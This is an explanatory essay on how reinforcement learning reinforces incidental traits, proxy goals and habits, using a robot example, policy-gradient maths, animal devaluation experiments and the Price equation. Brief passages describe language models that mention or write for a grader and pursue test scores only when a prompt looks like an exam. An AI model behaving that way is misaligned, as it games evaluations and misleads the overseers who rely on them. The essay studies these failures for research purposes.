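# Unrelated habits learned in training: how spurious behaviours arise, spread and interfere with other goals

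## Policies, rewards and the features that come along with them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it behaves more often as it did in its better-scoring attempts. Engineers long used the method mainly for games and robots, but it is now also a standard stage in building the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The algorithm strengthens whatever the system did when it scored well, including behaviours that did nothing for the score, such as a turn of phrase, a detour, or a tendency to move towards a landmark that happened to be near the goal. Some of these behaviours persist after training as unintended habits. They can appear in settings very different from the one where they began, and they can interfere with other things the system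 should do.

### A robot and a red door

Suppose a company wants a robot to fetch parcels in office buildings. The robot has a camera, and several times a second it drives forward, turns, stops or closes its gripper. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. A policy can be as simple as that of a thermostat, an example Lambert (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which switches the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The robot's policy is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers (its *parameters*) that takes the camera image and outputs a probability for each possible action. The robot draws its action from those probabilities, so it may act differently each time it is in the same corridor. The training algorithm needs this variation to have different actions to select from.

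A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task. Here it starts when the robot sets off and ends when the robot has the parcel or runs out of time. The rollout then receives a *reward*, which is 1 if the gripper closed on the parcel within two minutes and 0 if it did not. This reward matches exactly what the designers want the policy to achieve, which is the *intended objective*.

The company trains the robot in hundreds of corridors, with the chairs and plants in new places each time. The *training distribution* is the range of situations a policy meets in training and how often each one occurs. In this one, because of how the staff handle the post, the parcel always happens to be next to the corridor's only red door. A robot that drives to the parcel would collect the same reward in every rollout as a robot that drives to the red door and grabs whatever it finds there.

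Then the company sells the robot to a building where parcels are left beside blue doors. The robot now operates in situations that differ from those in training, a change known as *distribution shift*. It may still find the parcel, or it may steer neatly round the chairs to the nearest red door and try to pick up a parcel that isn't there.

Real systems have failed in a similar way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a game-playing agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They name two conditions for this kind of failure. First, training must be varied enough for the skill itself to carry over, since a policy that has only memorised a sequence of moves will break down in a new place and pursue nothing. Second, another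 aim must coincide with the rewarded one in training and diverge from it afterwards. The robot meets both conditions because it learned to steer around shifting furniture, and the door and the parcel were always together in training. These conditions make the failure possible but not certain. Langosco and colleagues expect a policy to adopt the substitute aim more readily when that aim is easier to learn, and a red door is easier to see from the far end of a corridor than a brown box.

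Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, stress that such cases can occur even when the designers have specified the reward correctly. In these cases, the policy earned full reward in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe the general problem as right outputs for the wrong reasons, and a score computed from outputs cannot reveal it.

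In the example, the red door is an *incidental feature*, a property of the training situations or rollouts that accompanies success but isn't part of what the designers wanted. Getting to the red door is a *proxy*, something that coincides with the intended objective in training but may not later. A *trait* is any property that a rollout either has or lacks, such as "ends at a red door" or "keeps to the left-hand wall". For a chatbot, a trait might be "uses the word *delve*" or "mentions the grader".

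"Trait" is a neutral term, and it is useful because traits can be counted. For example, researchers can compare a thousand rollouts from before training with a thousand from after to see whether the share with a given trait has risen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses the trait as its unit of study and examines which training pressures make some traits more common.

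### What the training update does

After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters a little. Many of the algorithms in use are elaborations of one idea, the *policy gradient*. It raises the probability of every action in a rollout in proportion to how much better than average the rollout scored, and lowers the probability of every action in a rollout that scored below average. In its oldest form, an algorithm called REINFORCE, the change that one rollout makes to the parameters $\theta$ is

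$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The sum runs over the steps $t$ of the rollout. At step $t$ the robot observed $s_t$ and took action $a_t$, to which the policy gave probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. $R$ is the reward for the whole rollout, $b$ (the *baseline*) is an estimate of the average reward in that situation, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

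The same formula applies to a language model, with a prompt in place of the corridor and a response in place of the drive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a compact version that weights each response by its reward minus the expected reward for its prompt.

Say the robot makes four drives down one corridor. Two end with the parcel in the gripper and two run out of time, so the average reward is 0.5. Every action in the two successful drives gets a weight of +0.5, and every action in the two failures gets −0.5. Suppose that in one of the successful drives the robot turned into a side passage and backed out before finding the parcel. The wrong turn also gets +0.5, because the grader contributes only the number $R$ to the formula, and $R$ contains no information about why the drive succeeded or which of its several hundred actions mattered.

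In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw". He pointed out that if three attempts out of a hundred at a maths problem reach the right answer, the algorithm makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in those three more likely, including those in steps that led nowhere.

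Karpathy calls the result noise, which seems right for the wrong turn. Side passages take extra time, so over thousands of drives they show up more often in failures than in successes, and the updates that discourage them outweigh those that encourage them. This averaging is why such a crude method works at all. It doesn't help with the red door, because every successful drive ended there and more drives of the same kind only repeat the coincidence. The camera images before each rewarded move showed both the door and the parcel. Some of the network's internal signals respond to red paint and others to cardboard, and the update strengthens whichever of them made the robot drive on.

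Finer-grained methods can give different actions in one rollout different weights. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, does this by training a second network to estimate at each step how much reward is still to come. Lambert contrasts it with simpler algorithms that give every token of a response the same weight. The second network can help with the side passage, where the expected reward visibly drops. It helps less with the door, because it also learns from scored rollouts, in which a red door predicts success as well as a parcel does. A grader could also score each step separately, but Karpathy objects that nobody has a good automatic way to decide how much credit a half-finished solution deserves.

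### How a language model comes by incidental features

A robot's policy may start from random parameters, but a language model has already been through two other kinds of training when reinforcement learning begins. It can pick up habits from each of them.

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Prediction is the only task at this stage, and there is no reward, so learning whatever regularly accompanies a piece of text improves the model's predictions. Lambert shows the effect with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that had only been pretrained. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a note on the Gregorian calendar.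 Web pages are full of unrelated text like this, and the model reproduced it along with the fact.

The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. People wrote most of the early examples, but other language models now write many of them. Each answer also has a length, a tone, a layout and the writer's favourite phrases, and the training does not distinguish these from the content.

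A model can inherit more than style from the "teacher" model that wrote its example answers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and traced its confusion about dates largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the confusion, while deleting those prompts from the data did not. They could not identify which examples passed on the confusion, or which features of those examples were responsible.

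The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the rewards have two main sources. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and its scores become the reward. In the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, supervised fine-tuning used roughly 10,000 examples, and the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Incidental features can be reinforced at this stage because the formula above credits everything in a high-scoring response. The reward model is also a trained network, so it may have learned to score features that merely accompanied the responses people preferred. Length is a familiar example, since the reward model can come to score length itself if the preferred answers tend to be longer.

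The other source of reward is an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. Lambert and others call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A sound check doesn't reward a feature such as length in itself, since a wrong answer earns nothing however long it is. But unrelated features can still be reinforced when they appear alongside a right answer. A correct response may also contain an odd phrase, a needless recalculation or a remark about who will mark it, and the single score at the end applies to the whole response.

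Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in rollouts, so earlier training stages largely determine what it can strengthen. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines the properties that a model brings into reinforcement learning and lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among their effects. For example, a phrase that pretraining made slightly common gets more chances to be reinforced than one that the model almost never produces.

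The output of one training stage can also become training material for another. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, the developers ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and kept the good outputs. These made up most of the roughly 800,000 examples used in another round of supervised fine-tuning. The developers of several 2026 models train separate specialists for different domains, then train a single final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. At each step, a trait that one reward produced by accident can become part of what the next model is trained on. Something like this seems to have happened with the habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI traced in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

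### From features to habits

Most incidental features have no lasting effect, or none that anyone would mind. Problems start when a feature becomes a *habit*, which is a trait that some context triggers and that persists when it no longer serves the objective under which the policy learned it. Driving to the red door served that objective in the training corridors, and became a habit in this sense when the parcels moved.

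The update formula explains in outline how a policy acquires a habit. It does not explain why the policy responds to the door rather than the parcel, or how strong the coincidence in training has to be for a habit to form.

The robot may drift towards red doors even when its job is to water the plants, though the company might have expected this habit to appear only in corridors with parcels in them. Training in one context would then have changed behaviour in another, and we can't predict from the formula alone how far such a change will spread.

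The habit of visiting a red door on the way to every parcel delays the robot by perhaps half a minute each time. It does more harm if a red door marks a room the robot must not enter, or if the habit slows the robot's learning when the company tries to teach it something new.

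## Telling a habit from a goal, a skill and a rewarded fault

Suppose the robot drives to a red door in a building where no parcels lie beside red doors. The corridor may have triggered a fixed routine, or the robot may be aiming for the door and able to reach it by any open route. It may be unable to recognise a parcel in its new surroundings. Or the company may have mistakenly rewarded it for reaching doors. These explanations imply different behaviour in the next building and require different repairs. Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats and devised a test for it.

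### The devaluation test

A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers a food pellet. An observer can't tell just by watching whether the rat presses to get the pellet or because the lever has come to trigger pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits the standard test for distinguishing the two to Adams and Dickinson, who developed it in the early 1980s.

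The experimenters make the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill of them or by pairing them with an injection that causes nausea. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets. If pellets still came, the rat could learn from them that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and a drop in pressing might reflect only this new learning.

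If a rat presses a lever less after the pellet it earns has lost its value, it must have connected the lever with the pellet, and the pellet with its current value. Psychologists call this pressing *goal-directed*. If the rat presses as much as before, they call the pressing a habit, even though, as Bouton (2021) notes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the rat would reject the pellet if offered one. The usual explanation is that reward has tied the response directly to the situation, and the pellet no longer plays any part in producing it.

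In the classic experiments, rats' lever-pressing was goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. But habit formation doesn't depend on repetition alone. Rats in Bouton's laboratory that were rewarded only for presses made during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas about 360 can be enough to form a habit when presses are rewarded throughout a session. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the reward is. Rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of the tones did. Bouton's explanation is that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward is certain. He also found that habits weaken when the rat moves to a different box and that goal-directed control can return, so the training had suppressed that control without erasing it.

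The robot also keeps driving to red doors after the habit has stopped being useful. The parcels are as valuable as before but have moved, whereas the rat's pellet lost its value while the surroundings stayed the same.

### Stored values and planned actions

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the two kinds of pressing with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The number estimates how much reward will eventually follow, and after each step the learner nudges it towards what it has just experienced:

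$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $\alpha$ is a step size. A *model-based* learner instead remembers what each action leads to and, when it needs an action's value, works it out by following the chain of consequences.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1. After training, the model-free rat has stored a value of about 1 for pressing the lever. The experimenters then make the pellet worthless. The model-based rat works out that pressing the lever leads to eating a pellet now worth 0, so it stops pressing. The model-free rat's stored value is still about 1, because that value doesn't record that the reward was a pellet, and the rat hasn't pressed the lever and eaten the pellet since the pellet changed.

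Daw and colleagues propose that the brain can choose actions by planning or by using stored values, and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Planning makes better use of scarce experience, so it dominates early in training. But each step of planning adds error, so after long training the stored value becomes more reliable for an action several steps from the food. This fits the finding that well-trained rats stop adjusting their lever presses but still adjust their visits to the food tray, which are one step from eating. Daw and colleagues call the evidence on tray visits less persuasive, however.

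Robots and language models are mostly trained with model-free algorithms, but the resulting policies aren't necessarily limited to habits. "Model-free" describes the training algorithm, and a large network trained this way might still learn to predict consequences internally. The rat's test needs care here too, because a policy usually doesn't observe its reward once training ends. If the company redefined the reward then, the robot would drive exactly as before. An informative test has to change something the policy can observe, for instance by telling a language model that nobody wants the usual result any more.

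### Why the test has worked badly in people

De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce habits in people through long training. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Students cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74%, and those who had trained on 33 trials per signal adapted about as well as those who had trained on two. In another experiment, people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Those who had practised for three days averaged about 11,400 presses and those who had practised for one day averaged 2,100, but the two groups adjusted equally well.

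Later work has not supported the method. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, also failed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some people who kept pressing for the devalued snack in the snack task still wanted it. Some researchers had instead argued that one day of the task is enough to create a habit, because many participants in both groups kept pressing. The 2026 study replaced food with money and devalued one reward by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their responses, and the 36 who adjusted less also rated the devalued reward as more pleasant.

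Experiments that use time pressure give better evidence that people have such habits. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarises an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised pressing particular keys for particular symbols and then learned that two of the keys had swapped. When they had to answer quickly, people with 4,000 practice trials made more of the old responses than people with about 40. The difference disappeared when they had more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, because slower control then had time to mask the habit.

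Even this result depends on the test. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training. The group that had to switch responses made far fewer of the old responses when given more time to prepare. Extra time made little difference for the group that had to withhold a response to a devalued outcome.

So continued responding is weaker evidence of a habit than the rat experiments suggest. It can also come from a strong trigger, weak control over that trigger, or an outcome that has kept its value. The same problem arises when a language model still writes for a grader after reading that nobody will grade it. It may be writing that way out of habit, or the message may have had little effect on whatever in the network represents being graded.

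Model-free learning isn't quite the same as habit, either. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that a model-free learner still acts on the value of past rewards, while a habit in the strict sense is only a link from situation to response. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adapted better to devaluation, but the strength of their model-free learning didn't predict how well they adapted.

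### Two definitions of goal misgeneralisation

In machine learning, *goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy trained with a correct reward remains competent in new situations but pursues a proxy for the intended goal. The two standard definitions differ on what counts as competent and on how to tell whether a policy is pursuing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. On one explanation, the policy is an *agent* acting to obtain some reward $R$. On the other, it is a *device* $d$ that simply maps situations to actions. They average over all the candidates of each kind:

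$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ give each candidate's plausibility before anyone has watched the policy. For the agent, a common choice is to make $p(\tau\mid R)$ proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so trajectories that collect more of the supposed reward are more likely. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, it earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

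Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid, where each candidate reward was for reaching a different square. One policy kept going to the place where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it is hard to choose sensible weights for every possible objective. For their video-game experiments, they therefore only showed that a plausible proxy existed.

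*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there after a little tuning, relative to learning the task from scratch. The tuning could be a better prompt or brief further training. The model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* of doing the task in that setting if it already does the task well there without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

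Shah's definition adds to Langosco's the requirement that the model be capable of the intended task, which changes how some cases are classified. If the parcels in the new building were wrapped in a reflective film that the robot's camera could not pick up, the robot would drive skilfully to a red door and earn nothing. This would be goal misgeneralisation under Langosco's definition but a failure of capability under Shah's, because no small amount of tuning would let the robot find the parcels. Shah and colleagues describe their definition of capability as provisional, and people could disagree about what counts as "a little tuning".

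### Four explanations and four tests

The tests below apply these ideas to a policy that has done something unwanted. It is sensible to check the training grader's score first, because a high score settles one question immediately.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded fault | Score the unwanted behaviour with the training grader | The score is high |
| Failure of capability | Tune the policy briefly on the intended task in the new setting | It still cannot do the task |
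| Misgeneralised goal | Separate the proxy from the intended objective and block the usual route to the proxy | The policy finds another route to the proxy |
| Habit | Remove the value of the usual outcome in a way the policy can observe | The behaviour continues in its usual context |

The grader test follows a distinction in Langosco and colleagues' paper. Unwanted behaviour scores highly on a misspecified reward, but a policy with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its own training reward once the situation changes. Applying the test requires the grader's real verdicts, which outsiders rarely have. For example, InstructGPT once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness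 first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right.

### Some hard cases

The grader gives the robot at the red door a score of 0, so its behaviour is not a rewarded fault. Nor is it a failure of capability, since an afternoon of further training teaches the robot to find parcels beside blue doors. If the company now stacks boxes across the usual route, a robot that has memorised a series of turns will drive into them. A robot that finds another way through the post room is pursuing the door as a goal under both definitions.

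Yet the mechanism may be very simple. A network that steers towards red and away from obstacles will reach the door from almost any starting point, much as a thermostat brings a room back to 70°F after someone opens a window. Suppose the company had also trained the robot to read a notice saying that there is no post today. If the robot reads the notice and drives to the red door anyway, its behaviour is a habit with respect to parcels but goal-directed with respect to doors. Both descriptions can hold because the devaluation test always concerns a particular outcome. Even a rat with a strong habit of pressing a lever can walk to it flexibly from wherever it is standing.

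Shah and colleagues describe a language model whose behaviour is harder to classify. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $j+o-6$. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before it answered. When the model was then given $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. But a habit of asking a question at the start of each problem would produce the same words. The prompt had also told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values, and it still asked a question when there were no unknowns, which looks more like a habit. A further test could allow the model only one message. If it found some other way to get a question answered first, that would support the goal description. If it just printed its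 question and stopped, a habit would be the simpler explanation.

A disposition that operates only in certain contexts can still be a goal, depending on how the model behaves while it is active. For example, a model might pursue high test scores whenever its prompt looks like an exam, and ignore scores otherwise. If it uses different means in different exams and drops a method that stops raising the score, it has a goal that a context activates. Hunger also comes and goes, and a hungry animal can pursue food in very inventive ways. Bouton found that habits depend more on context than goal-directed actions do, but depending on context isn't enough to make a disposition a habit. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for goals like this because it attributes goals to a model only in a particular setting, so one model can have different goals in different settings.

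### Whether a goal is only a description

Both definitions draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the view behind this stance is that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well the description fits.

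*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from either behaviour or a system's internal workings, because any measurement reflects only how well the system fits a formal model that the researcher chose. The choice matters because the same behaviour can fit several goals. A tennis player who wins quickly may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. Even a habit counts as a goal if the goal is defined as behaving in just that way. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring that the task attributed to a model be non-trivial, which helps, but someone still has to judge what is trivial.

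Researchers have nevertheless built useful measures on the same idea. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well the assumption that a system is optimising a given quantity predicts what it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a policy's average result on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

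Here $\pi$ is the actual policy, $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi^*_c$ makes full use of the same capabilities $c$. Suppose random driving would find 5% of the parcels, the robot's abilities would allow it to find 85%, and it finds 21%. Its score for parcels is $(21-5)/(85-5)=0.2$. If it reaches 81% of red doors, with the same two reference figures, its score for doors is 0.95. A clumsy robot can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, so the score distinguishes lack of skill from lack of pursuit.

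The objection survives in part, because someone had to think of scoring red doors. The robot might score just as well on "reach the warmest colour in view". The two descriptions give different predictions only in a building with an orange door, and there the robot's behaviour will fit one of them better. That seems enough for predicting what a policy will do next, even if no further fact makes one description the robot's real goal.

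### What behaviour leaves open about the mechanism

Neither definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the network to contain a goal. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a model need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. Some writers on AI safety worry about *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained network searches for actions that score well on an objective it represents internally. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can happen without such a search, and they do not claim to have demonstrated that a network performs one.

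The rat experiments show that the same behaviour can have different causes. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps rats sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes them insensitive even after moderate training. Two rats may press a lever for an unwanted pellet at the same rate, one because long practice built a habit and the other because an injury removed its ability to plan. Researchers could separate these causes only by intervening in the brain.

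Parts of the same neural network may favour different outcomes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect coins, with one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, the reward estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent kept running past it.

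## How reward strengthens behaviour that did not earn it

The policy gradient gives a wrong turn the same credit as the moves that found the parcel, but much of that misplaced credit cancels out over thousands of drives. The credit left for a trait depends on how closely the trait goes together with reward. For a simplified version of training, a few lines of algebra give the exact relationship.

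### The covariance rule

Sort the rollouts that a policy might produce into types, finely enough that all rollouts of one type earn the same reward and either all have the trait or all lack it. The policy produces type $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that type earns reward $r_i$. The number $z_i$ is 1 if the type has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the trait's overall rate is $\bar z=\sum_i p_i z_i$. Now suppose that training multiplies the probability of each type by the exponential of its reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

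$$p_i(\beta)=\frac{p_i(0)\,e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{\beta r_j}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the amount of training. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, by $\beta=1$ the odds of success have grown by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

This is an idealisation, because real training adjusts a network's parameters and cannot set each probability separately. But it is close to what developers do when they penalise a policy for moving away from the model it started as, which they often do. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting objective as the expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. The formula above gives the policy that maximises this objective, with $\beta=1/c$.

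Differentiating the formula gives $dp_i/d\beta=p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. A type therefore becomes more common if it scores above average. Multiplying by $z_i$ and summing over the types gives the change in the trait's rate:

$$\frac{d\bar z}{d\beta}=\sum_i p_i z_i (r_i-\bar r)=\mathbb{E}[zr]-\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\operatorname{Cov}(z,r).$$

The *covariance* on the right is positive when rollouts with the trait score better on average than rollouts without it. For a trait that is simply present or absent, it equals

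$$\bar z\,(1-\bar z)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}).$$

Only the two groups' average scores matter here, not why they differ. *Physics of RL* describes this rule informally as the behavioural selection model, in which patterns of thought that correlate with high reward become more common during training.

The factor $\bar z(1-\bar z)$ is zero for a trait that never occurs, however well it would score. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it before or after training.

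### A verbal tic that does nothing

Suppose a language model solves problems either by a method M, which always earns a reward of 1, or by other methods, which always earn 0. It starts out using M half the time. It also has a verbal tic, which appears in 20% of the rollouts that use M and 10% of the rest. The tic doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

The tic appears in 15% of all rollouts, and the average reward is 0.5. Half of 20%, or 10%, of rollouts both have the tic and earn the reward. The covariance is therefore $0.10-0.15\times0.5=0.10-0.075=0.025$, which is positive, so the tic becomes more common.

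| Amount of training $\beta$ | Share using M | Rate of the tic | Covariance with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 15.0% | 0.025 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 17.3% | 0.020 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 18.8% | 0.010 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 19.8% | 0.002 |

As M approaches 100%, the tic settles at 20%. By then almost every rollout earns a reward of 1, so rollouts with the tic no longer score better than those without it, and the tic stops becoming more common. They don't score worse either, so training doesn't remove it.

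Even a mildly harmful tic can spread for a while. If it spoils one in ten of the M rollouts in which it appears, its covariance with reward starts at 0.0165. This is positive because rollouts with the tic are more likely to use M. Once the model always uses M, rollouts with the tic are compared only with other M rollouts, and the covariance falls to −0.016. Any further training would then remove the tic. With these starting figures, the tic could spoil up to 29% of the M rollouts it appears in and still grow at first. A trait's rise early in training is therefore weak evidence that it helps.

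### The same equation in biology

Biologists have a general version of this result, which George Price published in 1970. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains it with a shopper choosing apples. Three apples have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The shopper takes only the best, so the average quality in the basket is 0.9, and selection has raised it by 0.4. If the shopper also bruised every apple while choosing, lowering each one's quality by 0.05, the average in the basket is 0.85. The Price equation separates the two effects:

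$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\sum_i p_i'\,(z_i'-z_i).$$

Primes mark values after selection, and $w_i=p_i'/p_i$ is the factor by which type $i$'s share has grown. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and the sum is the rest, such as the bruising. The equation also covers traits without a natural numerical scale. Mann gives the example of a child who picks all the red balls out of a bin, where each ball can be scored 1 if it is red and 0 if it is not. The values of $z$ above are assigned the same way.

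For the tic at $\beta=1$, $w$ is 1.46 for rollouts that use M and 0.54 for the others. The covariance of $w$ with the tic is 0.023, which accounts for the tic's whole rise from 15.0% to 17.3%. The second term is zero because a response cannot lose its tic once it is written.

Price's equation holds for any set of growth factors, so it cannot show by itself that reward caused a trait to spread. The covariance rule's main assumption is that $w_i$ depends only on the reward of type $i$. This assumption fails in real networks because the same parameters produce every response. An update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses, including responses to prompts the model did not see in training.

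Natural selection can also be analysed as a learning algorithm. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) does this and proves that, in the long run, selection is an optimal algorithm for the basic problem that evolving populations face. But a process can be very good at raising average reward and still keep traits that contribute nothing to it, as the tic shows.

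### Measuring the pressures in training

Much of the discussion of why misaligned traits spread has been qualitative. People describe plausible pressures in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and other organisations introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for expressing such pressures as quantities. It is meant to make competing arguments comparable, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

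Researchers could use the covariance rule to predict how the tic's frequency will change. They could collect 1,000 rollouts, record which ones have the tic and what each one scored, and calculate the covariance between the two. They could then continue training and compare the predicted change with the actual one. A large discrepancy would suggest a cause other than direct selection on this task, such as a similar trait that training rewards elsewhere.

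They would also need to look at each kind of task separately. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards. Working forwards suits puzzles that ask for the result of a calculation, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting number. The model first chose between the two methods at random and got about 80% of the easier puzzles right. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles then taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%.

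In other runs, 75% or 90% of the puzzles suited forward working, and the share of forward working rose to match. The model had learned when to work forwards, and the increase came from the mix of puzzles. Someone who looked only at the total might have thought that training had instilled a general preference for working forwards.

### Small samples and early luck

The covariance rule describes the average update, but each update depends on a limited number of rollouts. With 1,000 rollouts, the sampling error in the tic's covariance is about 0.006, small enough to detect the true value of 0.025. With eight rollouts, a common number to sample for each prompt, the error is about 0.063. Many batches of eight will therefore make the tic less likely just because it happened to appear in incorrect answers.

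Geodesic uses a toy model to show how the effects of this kind of chance can persist through later batches. Two actions earn the same high reward, a third earns less, and the policy starts out equally likely to choose either of the good ones. In simulated training, some runs came to strongly favour one good action and some the other. The differences were smaller with larger batches and smaller steps, which bring each update closer to the average.

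The feedback comes from the way the policy gradient works in this model. The policy has an adjustable score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. On average, an update changes an action's score in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the action's current probability. Two equally good actions have the same $r_i-\bar r$, but the more common one has a larger $\pi_i$ and so gets the larger increase. Geodesic proves that the ratio between them keeps growing if one starts ahead. Under the exponential update, that ratio would never change.

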